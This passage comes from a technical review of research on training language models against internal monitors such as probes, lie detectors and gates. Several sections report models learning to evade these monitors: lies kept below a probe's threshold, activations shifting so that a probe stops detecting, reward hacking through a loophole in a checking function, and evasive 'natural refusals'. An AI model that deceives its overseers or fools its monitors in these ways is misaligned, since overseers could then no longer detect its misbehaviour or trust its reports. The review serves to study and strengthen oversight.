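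Over a run, the weights of the updated and retrained linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so a 90-degree turn means that the probe's final direction had almost nothing to do with its first. A likely explanation is that each training step weakens the difference the probe currently relies on, so the next fit relies on others. Ordinary drift of the kind that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured could also contribute, as could the fitting itself, because harmful and harmless texts differ in many ways and two fits can pick different ones.

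Refitting leaves other ways to lower the loss, and only one of them is an improvement in behaviour:

| Change during training | Loss under a frozen probe | Loss under a refitted probe | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations shift together | Falls | Returns to its old value | Continue |
| The model writes harmless text instead | Falls | Falls | Stop |
| Harmful and harmless activations become hard to separate with a straight boundary | Can fall | Can fall | May continue |
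| Activations shift for the model's own answers but not for the labelled texts | Falls | Falls | Continue |

The last row follows from how the researchers refit the probe. They train it on BeaverTails answers but apply the loss to answers the model has just written. If the model represented its own harmful answers differently from similar content in the dataset, it could lower the loss without changing its behaviour. The large drop in StrongREJECT scores shows that this wasn't the main effect here. A developer could guard against it by labelling some of the current model's answers and adding them to the training data for each refit.

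Whether training follows the second row or the third probably depends on how easily the model can do without the property. A language model can answer a harmful prompt with harmless text, and neither part of the loss penalises that. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* removed this option by giving a small network a task it couldn't do without the monitored feature. Frequent refits ruled out simple shifts and rotations, but linear probes fitted afterwards at the trained layer reached an AUROC of only 0.62. Refitting therefore works best for behaviour that the model can drop without doing much worse on its main objective. If the main objective also rewarded the harmful behaviour, the pressure to hide it would be stronger. The September study doesn't test that case, because its models had no other objective apart from the KL penalty.

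### Honesty under pressure

For honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted probes on honest and dishonest answers from Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, using the part in which models lie on instruction. They probed 16 of the model's middle and later layers, trained the model for 30 steps and updated the probes continuously.

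MASK, the test they used, compares the belief a model states when asked plainly with its later answer under pressure to say something else. The honesty score is the share of prompts on which the second answer doesn't contradict the first. On 100 prompts, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, to 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and to 0.75 with a polytope of linear boundaries. Scores on the general benchmarks held up.

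The answers stayed coherent. One prompt was a request for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model produces the correct answer when asked plainly whether the dinosaur was real, but here it wrote a story of suppressed records and whistleblowers. The model trained against the polytope wrote that the dinosaur "is not a fabrication" and described the fossil evidence. Gains varied by type of prompt. Training against the linear probe raised the score for known facts from 0.81 to 1.00 but left the score for statistics at 0.60.

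The size of the overall gain is uncertain. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences between detectors could be partly due to chance. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the same 100 prompts, and picking the highest of up to 30 noisy scores tends to exaggerate an improvement. The harmfulness results in the table don't have this problem, since they come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

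There is also no honesty run with a frozen probe. The improvement shows that training against updated dishonesty probes can make a model contradict itself less, but the only evidence that refitting makes the difference comes from the harmfulness runs.

### What "natural refusals" look like

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an earlier version of the work, was presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. It covers only harmfulness and linear probes, and it calls the two kinds of refitting "warm-retrain" and "reinit". The main finding is the same, but the title could mislead readers because the models hardly ever decline a request. At the selected checkpoints of the continuously updated runs in the September study, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts.

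The "natural refusals" are answers that evade the request. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama defined a "bomb" as an especially flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some answers praise the question enthusiastically and then turn to something harmless. Others only appear to comply, such as a program with a stated harmful purpose but no working code for it.

The September study also reports a lot of disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. For example, a request for a strategy to post fake customer reviews produced an introductory sentence followed by the bare numbers from 1 to 61. This happens because the loss rewards activations for leaving the harmful region but doesn't specify where they should go, and some end up where the upper layers can't produce sensible text.

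StrongREJECT gives a low score to a broken answer as well as to a careful one, so the table overstates how well the models learned to handle harmful requests. The general benchmarks don't reveal the damage either, because their questions are harmless. On 250 safe prompts of the kind that models often refuse by mistake, refusals stayed at or below 6%, but that is only partly reassuring for models that rarely refuse in words. Counting disrupted or evasive answers to the same prompts would be a better test.

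Hinge loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gave very similar trade-offs between harmfulness and benchmark scores on Mistral. Hinge loss stops pushing a token's score down once it is below −1, whereas cross-entropy keeps pushing it down slightly. To get proper refusals, a developer would probably have to add examples of them.

### What fresh probes could still read

A refitted probe that has taken part in training is an unreliable measure of what the activations still contain. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a text encoder learned to predict sentiment while a classifier learned to predict the writer's race from the encoder's output, and the encoder was also trained to make that classifier fail. After 50 passes through the data, the classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the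 same data once the encoder was fixed, reached 56.0%, so training had made race harder to read from the output but had not removed it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result, in which training weakened the predictions of the classifier used during training, but a classifier fitted afterwards could still recover much of the information.

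Those projects aimed to remove the information that an overseer wants to keep, but the test is the same. The September study applied it by fitting new linear probes to the selected checkpoints. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, on 250 held-out examples of each class.

| Model trained against | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
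| Updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Updated non-linear polytope | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had found something similar for toxicity. In the September study, frozen probes led to nearly the same figures, 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama with a linear probe. Harmfulness was therefore about as readable in models that had stopped giving harmful answers as in models that hadn't, so a good score from a fresh probe is not evidence that behaviour has improved.

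The fresh probes also did about as well on other data, with a few larger drops. On the original Mistral's answers to the fine-tuning prompts, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 after training against the polytope. On MASK, where AUROC was only 0.73 even on the original Qwen, it fell to 0.69. With 100 examples per class, these drops could be partly noise.

Using only the best layer's result can hide losses at other layers. When the researchers fitted a new probe at every layer after every step, harmfulness remained readable almost everywhere, but some later layers became harder to read in the runs that retrained the probe from scratch. This narrows the claim in the earlier workshop abstract, which said that a fresh probe still works "at every layer" after training with either kind of refitting. A developer whose monitor reads one layer would need the figure for that layer.

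Fresh probes may also respond to dangerous subject matter, not only to harm. In another harmless recipe from the trained Llama, the fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Such a probe can help show that the model still represents the topic, but it could cause false alarms in use.

### Scale and durability

All of these results come from short runs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Runs of 30 or 50 steps were long enough for a model to evade a frozen probe, but they may be too short for it to find a more complicated way around a refitted one. The difficulty in some later layers could be an early sign of such evasion or a side effect that would not grow with more training, and longer runs would show which.

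The change in behaviour was also easily undone. The researchers fine-tuned four Llama models that had been trained against refitted probes, using 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, and all four lost their gains. The StrongREJECT score of the model trained against the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional refusal training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. This may be because the probe training had changed the model only through a small adapter, which the new training overrode, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. Anyone who keeps updating a model after training it against a probe would have to test its behaviour again after each update, even if the new data are harmless.

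## Using a monitor to supply rewards or labels

A developer can also use a probe's score as a reward, or to label the better of two answers in a dataset, without sending a gradient through the probe. Which model's activations the probe reads determines whether the model being trained can improve its score by changing its activations as well as its text.

### What a frozen copy rules out

Suppose the model in training writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the developer runs both through an unchanged copy of the original model. The probe's score is

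s = σ(w · h₀(x, y) + b)

where h₀ is the copy's activation. The trained model's weights affect this score only through the choice of y, so the score of a given text can't drift, and a model that comes to represent a lie differently gains nothing unless it also writes something different.

Reinforcement learning then changes the weights in proportion to

(r − r̄) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt, and p is the probability that the trained model gives the answer. The probe contributes only the number r, so training never gets the direction w in which to push the activations.

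The frozen copy and the probe together form a text classifier, and the model can still learn to write text that this classifier misjudges. If the original model gives a misleading but careful-sounding answer once in fifty attempts, and the probe scores it as honest, training can make it the usual answer. The risk probably grows as the model's answers become less like the texts the developer used to fit the probe. Running every answer through a second model also uses much of the computation that probes normally save.

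### A lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this in a setting that rewards a model for fooling the probe. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one says everything is normal. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data to detect deception from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used it to help label the rest.

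The set-up imitates a developer with two groups of labellers. The low-cost labellers prefer lies that they don't recognise as lies. The high-cost labellers prefer the truth, but they see only the answers that the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The chance that the dataset lists the lie as the better answer is

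P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper states 5% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its rewards.)

They trained on these labels in two ways. DPO learns directly from the fixed pairs. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, first trains a reward model to predict the labels. The language model then writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average. The probe is used only for the labelling, and it reads only the original model's activations.

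With GRPO, the trained model's deception rate depended sharply on the share of lies the probe caught during labelling. The model's answers were deceptive 8% of the time when the probe caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%. Deception rates above 85% generally occurred in runs where the probe caught less than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

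The trained model must have learned which kind of lie the probe misses, because the labels alone can't explain the 93%. At a detection rate of 57%, the lie is the preferred answer in 0.43 × 73% + 0.57 × 12% = 38% of pairs, so a model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss should do better by telling the truth. Nearly all the trained model's answers scored below the threshold used in labelling, which supports this explanation.

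Many of those answers still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also raised more false alarms. The model had learned only to keep its lies below the threshold used for labelling.

### Detection rate, exploration and KL strength

A high detection rate protects partly by making undetected lies rare in the data, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn to recognize them. A better reward model needs fewer examples, and when Cundy and Gleave trained one on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, the language model generally became more deceptive at a given detection rate. Some of the protection in their main runs therefore came from a weak reward model. Raising the detection rate also increases false positives, and catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

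Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO compares eight of the model's own answers to the same prompt, so the model learns directly which wording scores better. DPO uses one prewritten pair of answers per prompt, and its deception rate rose only gradually as the labels increasingly favoured lies. But GRPO also uses a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

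The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model, limits how far training can exploit a rare mistake. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β), where p₀ is the answer's probability under the reference model and r is its reward. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 98% of the time, for a reward of 1, and tells an undetected lie 2% of the time, for a reward of 2. The best policy then lies 5% of the time at β = 1, 53% at β = 0.25 and 99.8% at β = 0.1.

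The experiments show the same pattern, although their β values aren't comparable with these because the reward model has its own scale. At a detection rate of about 70%, β values below 0.05 gave about 90% undetected lies, and deception fell toward zero as β rose. At about 90% detection, β mattered much less. The evasion was easy to see at β = 0.001, a very weak penalty, because every answer followed one template of vague "initial reports". At the default of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so someone skimming them wouldn't notice anything odd.

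One variant drops the high-cost labellers and rejects every answer the probe flags. This saves a lot of labelling, but it punishes truthful answers that the probe flags by mistake, which teaches the model to avoid being flagged as well as to avoid lying. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, the variant produced mostly honest models at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but one run at 95% produced a much more deceptive model.

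*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, holding the KL divergence near 0.15 at every size. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The cheaper variant did about as well as the standard one at high detection rates. Refitting the probe on the trained models' activations left the rates of undetected deception unchanged, apart from variation between runs. That fits the argument about frozen copies, since a shift in activations didn't hide the remaining lies.

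Larger models didn't fix the problem of unfamiliar text. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the probe on other models' answers, and at high detection rates it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's own truthful answers. They found that deception in the final model depended about as much on how deceptive the reference model was as on how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. These are correlations across runs, but they make sense because a KL penalty toward a dishonest reference model preserves its dishonesty.

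### Rewarding corrections of false claims

The method of Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses one set of probes to trigger corrections and another to reward them. They call it reinforcement learning from feature rewards, or RLFR. They fitted all the probes on activations from the original Gemma 3 12B, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. A training step goes as follows:

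1. The current model writes long answers to factual questions.
2. The frozen original model reads the answers. One probe marks each factual claim, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false.
3. For a sample of the claims that score at least 0.7, training uses 32 short follow-ups per claim. Each one maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
4. The frozen model reads the follow-ups, and a probe for corrections or one for retractions predicts whether the follow-up succeeds. The frozen model also acts as a text judge. A vague follow-up gets 0 and an unreadable one gets −0.2, whatever the probe's score.
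5. Training reinforces the follow-ups that score above the average for their claim, with a KL penalty.

The reward for a retraction can't exceed 0.65, while a good correction can earn up to 0.95, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it.

When the finished system runs, the probes read the trained model instead of the frozen one. The system generates 32 follow-ups per flagged claim, keeps the best and inserts it into the answer before the model continues. Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model working alone. The fall has three parts, which the average counts of false claims make easier to follow:

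| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 | 17.5 → 15.8 |
| Inserted follow-ups lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 | 15.8 → 9.6 |
| Follow-ups fix or retract false claims, minus true claims they spoil | 13 | 9.6 → 7.4 |

Only the first part measures a change in what the model writes unaided. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the change doesn't come from saying less. Much of the second part needed no reward training. Prasad and colleagues report in a blog post on the method that inserting the original model's own follow-ups already gave an in-context reduction of 24.9%.

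Training also made the model less likely to keep true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The probe made about one such mistake per answer. The model kept between 29% and 44% of those claims before training and almost none afterwards. A follow-up that maintained a flagged claim earned no reward, so the model learned to change flagged claims even when they were true.

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 follow-ups, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. In both cases, the chosen follow-ups fixed about 23% of the correctly flagged claims and retracted about 32% or 33%. Training therefore doesn't seem to have degraded the probes' ranking of follow-ups.

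This is a weak test, though. A single follow-up from the trained model fixed or retracted 52% of those claims, compared with 55% for the best of 32, so even a probe that had lost much of its accuracy might have produced a similar total. The test also doesn't cover the claim-detecting probe, whose fixed threshold caught only 56% of hallucinations after training.

The experiment can't support the blog post's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. Rewards were computed on a frozen copy, so the model could not have increased its reward by changing its representations without changing its text.

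### Rewards read from the model in training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a deception probe that read the activations of the model being trained, rather than those of a frozen copy. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The model could pass without solving the problem by defining its own version of the function that checks its code. Each answer the probe flagged lost as much reward as a correct solution earns. No gradient passed through the probe.

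To separate the two kinds of evasion, they scored each answer twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. A low score on the original's activations means the text itself evades the probe. A gap between the two scores means the trained model's activations have shifted. In the runs with this penalty, the model first found text that the probe missed. Its activations shifted later, once cheating had become common, which lowered the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

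Rewarding a model based on a probe's score can shift its activations even when no gradient passes through the probe, if the probe reads the model being trained. A likely reason is that reinforcing low-scoring answers also reinforces the internal computation that gave them low scores. The shift was concentrated at the probe's layer and a nearby earlier one, so probes at other layers might still have worked.

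The activations can shift even if the model never cheats. In one run, the probe's threshold was so low that it initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing and the model still wasn't exploiting the loophole, so the run looked like a success from the model's answers alone. But when Wong and colleagues ran stored examples of cheating through the trained model, the probe caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training.

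Leaving flagged answers out of training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift. The model then never learns that an unflagged answer earns more than a flagged one. It still learned to cheat with text that the probe missed. A model trained on a frozen copy's scores could learn to do the same.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that gave the right label 90% or 70% of the time, with random errors. These prevented cheating at least as well as the real probe, which they attribute to the errors having no pattern for the model to exploit. The probe's low detection rate is probably also part of the explanation. Working code earns 3.5 points, and a flag subtracts 3. With a monitor that catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. In a test before training, the real probe caught only 51% of cheating, so cheating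 would have earned about 2 on average, more than an honest attempt, even before the model had learned to evade the probe.

### Labels and losses on the same task

Wehner and Fritz used toxicity probes both to choose labels and as a loss. They worked with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before any alignment training and fitted linear probes at layer 20 on 500 answers each. A text classifier labeled these answers for toxicity and later measured how toxic the trained models were.

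In the labelling arm, the original model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. DPO training used the answer the probe scored least toxic as the preferred one and the answer it scored most toxic as the rejected one. All the scores came from the original model before training began, so this arm also amounts to scoring with a frozen copy. A comparison run used the text classifier to choose the pairs. Before training, 23% of answers were toxic.

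| Source of the DPO labels | Toxic answers | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity remained readable after training on probe labels, but appeared less readable after training on classifier labels. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to separate answers by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. In both cases, however, the model is trained only on pairs of texts, not on the scores. A more specific explanation may be that pairs chosen by a probe differ along a direction the model already represents, so learning to tell them apart reuses that direction.

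The 0.770 figure probably overstates how much information the classifier labels removed. The held-out probes, fitted before training, still reached 0.866 on the same model, so at least that much was linearly readable. A probe fitted to the current activations should match that with enough data, but after training, the model wrote few toxic answers to use as positive examples. I would put little weight on the exact gap between 0.770 and 0.926.

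In the other arm, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. They kept the probe's weights fixed and backpropagated through it to update the model. They wanted the model to learn from toxic text without becoming more toxic.

| Penalty during fine-tuning | Toxic answers | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
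|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes, in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty achieved little. With 100 test prompts, each toxicity rate has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the difference between 35% and 38% could be due to chance. The probes kept most of their ranking accuracy, but Wehner and Fritz suspect that the probes' scores fell overall and would need a lower threshold, much as in the frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

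The two arms aren't a clean comparison of labels and losses. DPO trained the model on its own answers with the sole aim of reducing toxicity, while the fine-tuning data in the other arm pulled the model toward toxic text. Every result comes from a single seed of a small model. Deception would be a harder test than toxicity, which is easy to detect in text without a probe.

### Ensembles and held-out probes

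Averaging several probes helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of ten equally good probes were independent, averaging would cut the typical error by a factor of 3.2. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be only about 1.35. The ten toxicity probes had learned quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. But they were all trained on the same classifier's labels, so an answer that the classifier mislabels could get a wrong score from all ten.

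In the DPO arm, using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 without lowering toxicity. In the fine-tuning arm, it made no clear difference. How the probes are combined may matter when their scores form a loss. Across four penalty strengths, toxicity averaged 35% when the probes were used one after another and 39% when they were averaged or picked at random, though this too rests on single runs. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can retrain the probe afterwards. Retraining can show whether the property is still readable, but it doesn't help if the model has already learned the wrong behaviour from a single probe's mistakes.

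A held-out probe, which takes no part in training, serves as a check. If the probe used in training loses accuracy and the held-out one doesn't, the model has probably adapted to the training probe. If both lose accuracy, general drift is an equally likely explanation. In the fine-tuning arm with one probe, the training probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without a penalty, and the held-out probes' AUROC was 0.010 lower. This is weak evidence of adaptation from one run.

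A monitor kept out of training can still share the weaknesses of the one used in training. Wong and colleagues also trained against a language model that judged the text for cheating, and its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, because they had similar weaknesses. The same could happen to held-out probes fitted on the same data as the probe used in training. A better check would use different training examples and a different source of labels.

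### Why the results differ

The studies gave their models different reasons to evade the monitor.

| Study | Activations scored | What a missed violation earns | Training text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Original model's | More than the truth | Model's own answers | Mostly deceptive at low detection rates |
| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Original model's | More than the truth | Fixed pairs | Under 25% deceptive at realistic detection rates |
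| Prasad and colleagues | Original model's | As much as a good correction | Model's own follow-ups | Fewer hallucinations, reward probes still usable |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | Trained model's | As much as a correct solution | Model's own answers | Most runs cheated, and activations shifted |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Original model's | No more than a harmless answer | Fixed pairs | Less toxicity, probes still accurate |

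Using a frozen copy explains why activations stayed readable in some of these studies, but it doesn't explain which models behaved well. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models and the models trained with RLFR both learned from scores on the original model's activations. The main difference is that an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth in Cundy and Gleave's setup, while a false correction that fooled the probe in RLFR earned no more than a true one. False corrections could still become more common if they were easier to write. Developers who use a monitor to counter an existing incentive to deceive are closer to Cundy and Gleave's situation.

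In both studies, a model that helped produce the probes' training data also judged the results. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to help generate their dataset and to judge deception, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time. In RLFR, Gemini labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, though Prasad and colleagues also audited the grades by hand. If Gemini systematically accepted some kind of false correction, the reward probe would learn to accept it too, training would make it more common, and the evaluation would count it as a success.

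## Penalties and extra targets that hold a monitor's meaning in place

Freezing a monitor rules out some changes entirely. An anchor makes a change costly instead, by adding a penalty that grows as some quantity moves away from a fixed reference. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, state the general problem as training a model on its task while keeping a violation ω below some tolerance. In practice, the developer minimises

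L = L_main + μ·ω

where μ is the weight of the penalty. Fel and colleagues point out that a finite weight need not enforce the limit exactly. How well an anchor protects a monitor also depends on what ω measures.

### What each kind of anchor holds fixed

In the table, R is a reference set of prompts, and a subscript 0 marks a value recorded before joint training. The last four penalties are averages over the prompts in R.

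| Held fixed | Penalty | Drift it limits | Drift it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's weights | ‖w − w₀‖² + (b − b₀)² | The main objective rewriting the monitor | Changes in the activations it reads |
| Monitor's scores | (g − g₀)² | Any change in scores on R, whatever the cause | Changes on other prompts |
| Labelled loss | −ln g if harmful, −ln(1 − g) if harmless | Wrong scores on labelled prompts | Changes on unlabelled prompts, hidden information in the scores |
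| Activations | ‖h − h₀‖² | Movement of the monitored layer on R | Changes in the monitor's weights, in other layers and on other prompts |
| Model's outputs | KL(p₀ ‖ p) | Changes in what the model writes on R | Any change in activations that later layers undo |

The simplest method is to penalize changes to the monitor's weights, but how tightly this limits changes in the monitor's output depends on the size of the activations. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* reports a typical activation length of about 6 in Mistral and 203 to 307 in Gemma models. For the same penalty, a weight change of length 0.01 can therefore move a logit by at most about 0.06 in Mistral but 2 to 3 in Gemma.

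Anchoring the scores also fixes their scale, which the main loss leaves undetermined when a gate multiplies another component's output. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026) studies gates that decide how much computation each token gets. It separates losses that shape the features a gate reads from losses that anchor the scale of its score, and finds that neither can replace the other. That system ties the score to how much the extra computation lowers the prediction loss. As with Ouro's gate, this target suits a gate that saves computation but not one that should detect harm.

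Labels tie the score to the property, but only if they don't change during training. Seo and colleagues needed a separate output anchor because their halting gate takes its labels from the model being trained. Labels also don't determine which of two properties a gate detects if the two always occur together. If the harmful training prompts are also the hard-to-predict ones, a gate that detects difficulty fits the labels perfectly.

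Fel and colleagues' reliance penalty addresses that case by penalising how much a model's answer changes when its activation moves along the direction of an unwanted concept. For a linear gate, moving the activation one unit along a difficulty direction v changes the logit by w·v, so the penalty would be (w·v)². They tested the idea on bird photographs in which the type of bird and the background always matched during training. The penalised model reached ceiling accuracy even on the group of images it handled worst. The developer doesn't always have to name the unwanted concept in advance. On chest x-rays, Fel and colleagues automated the search for misleading concepts and again reached ceiling accuracy on the worst-handled group.

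Activation anchors can cover a whole layer or only a few directions. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) first measures how personality traits in the prompt shift a frozen model's activations on harmful requests. It then penalises the difference between activations with and without a trait, only along the main directions of those shifts. For a frozen linear probe, the narrowest version would penalise (w·h − w·h₀)², which is a score anchor measured in logits.

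Anchoring only a few features leaves more room for the rest of the model to change. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects a small set of internal features that causally affect behaviour and holds them near their values in the original model. This suppressed emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, and the model still learned the task. But the misbehaviour could return with longer training, and the evidence suggested that earlier computation was bypassing the anchored features. A monitor that reads only those features could look unchanged while behaviour got worse.

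A KL penalty on outputs gives a monitor the least direct protection. In the earlier four-prompt example, the quarter turn left the old probe unable to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If training also builds the reverse rotation into the next layer, every output stays the same, so the KL divergence is zero. The frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* failed in a similar way despite a KL penalty, which covered only harmless exchanges.

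Different anchors may still preserve a model's general ability equally well. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) trained one model to maximise a measure of its attention patterns. The measure reached 1.41, and the model scored 28% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models with anchors on attention, output probabilities or weights all kept the measure near 0.5 and MMLU near the original score. The comparison didn't include a monitor, so it doesn't show that these anchors work equally well for oversight.

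### The two-input gate with an anchor

In the earlier example with a label weight of 0.2, joint training left the gate at 0.10 on a harmful input and 0.80 on a hard but harmless one. Suppose the developer first trains the gate on labels alone, records scores of 0.95 and 0.05 for these two inputs, and then adds 5(g − g₀)² to the joint loss. On the harmful input, training now minimises

2g − 0.2·ln g + 5(g − 0.95)²

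The derivative is 2 − 0.2/g + 10(g − 0.95), which is zero at g = 0.78. On the harmless input, training minimises

−g − 0.2·ln(1 − g) + 5(g − 0.05)²

and the derivative, −1 + 0.2/(1 − g) + 10(g − 0.05), is zero at g = 0.13. The gate responds to harm again, although the labels are as weak as before.

| Anchor weight μ | Gate on the harmful input | Gate on the harmless input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
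| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

No finite anchor weight μ restores the recorded scores, because the main loss still has a gradient at those scores and the anchor's gradient there is zero. For large weights, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/μ. With μ = 5, the gate works at a threshold of 0.5 but misses the harmful input at 0.8, where the original gate would have caught it. A developer who adds an anchor therefore still has to check the threshold after training.

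### Inputs outside the reference set

The intervention might also raise the main loss at a rate of 2 on a second harmful input that is not in the reference set. The loss on that input is unchanged, so if the gate can score each input separately, its score there still settles at 0.10. The anchored input would pass every check, but the gate would miss the second one.

A real gate uses the same weights for every input, so an anchor can protect other inputs indirectly. For a linear gate, the anchor's gradient on the weights is a multiple of the anchored input's activation. Suppose that activation is (2, −1), and one training step adds 0.1 × (2, −1) to the weights. The logits of four inputs then change as follows:

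| Activation | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| (2, −1), the anchored input | +0.5 |
| (2, 1) | +0.3 |
| (1, 2) | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.4 |

The anchor helps with inputs whose activations are similar to those of the reference examples. It doesn't help detect harmful inputs whose activations are orthogonal to them, and it makes harmful inputs whose activations point the opposite way harder to detect. A reference set for a harmfulness gate therefore needs every kind of harm the gate should catch, along with difficult harmless prompts that might trigger the gate by mistake.

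Some developers want the model to be free to change outside the reference set. In *Axis-LoRA* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), four adapters learn to help a search system distinguish personal memories that differ in time, place, person or event. The penalty keeps each adapter's representations close to the original model's on general web-search text, but leaves the adapters free to specialise on the memory data. That suits an adapter meant to change on new data, but a monitor needs protection on exactly the data where the main objective pushes it to change.

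### Steering gates anchored to a constant

The most direct measurement of an anchor on a gate comes from the study of steering gates, by Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues. Steering adds a fixed vector d to a model's activations to bring out an attribute, such as writing in German or being formal. The gate sets the strength from the current activation:

α = w·h + b, and h becomes h + α·d

Only the gates train, on text that shows the attribute, with the loss

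L = L_text + μ·average of (α − α*)²

The average covers all layers and tokens. The reference α* is the best constant strength for that family of models, such as 0.5 for Llama and 3 for Qwen. Gurgurov and colleagues added the penalty because gates could otherwise shrink to very low strengths or stop acting.

The table gives average scores over nine languages and 14 behaviours. For most attributes, the score combines how well the answer shows the attribute with how well it addresses the question.

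| Model | Constant strength | Gate without anchor | Gate with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 81.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 78.6 |

On the smaller model, a gate without an anchor was no better than a constant. The anchored gate had a slight tuning advantage, because the researchers used held-out data to choose the anchor's weight from 0 (no anchor), 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They report this comparison for only two of their nine models.

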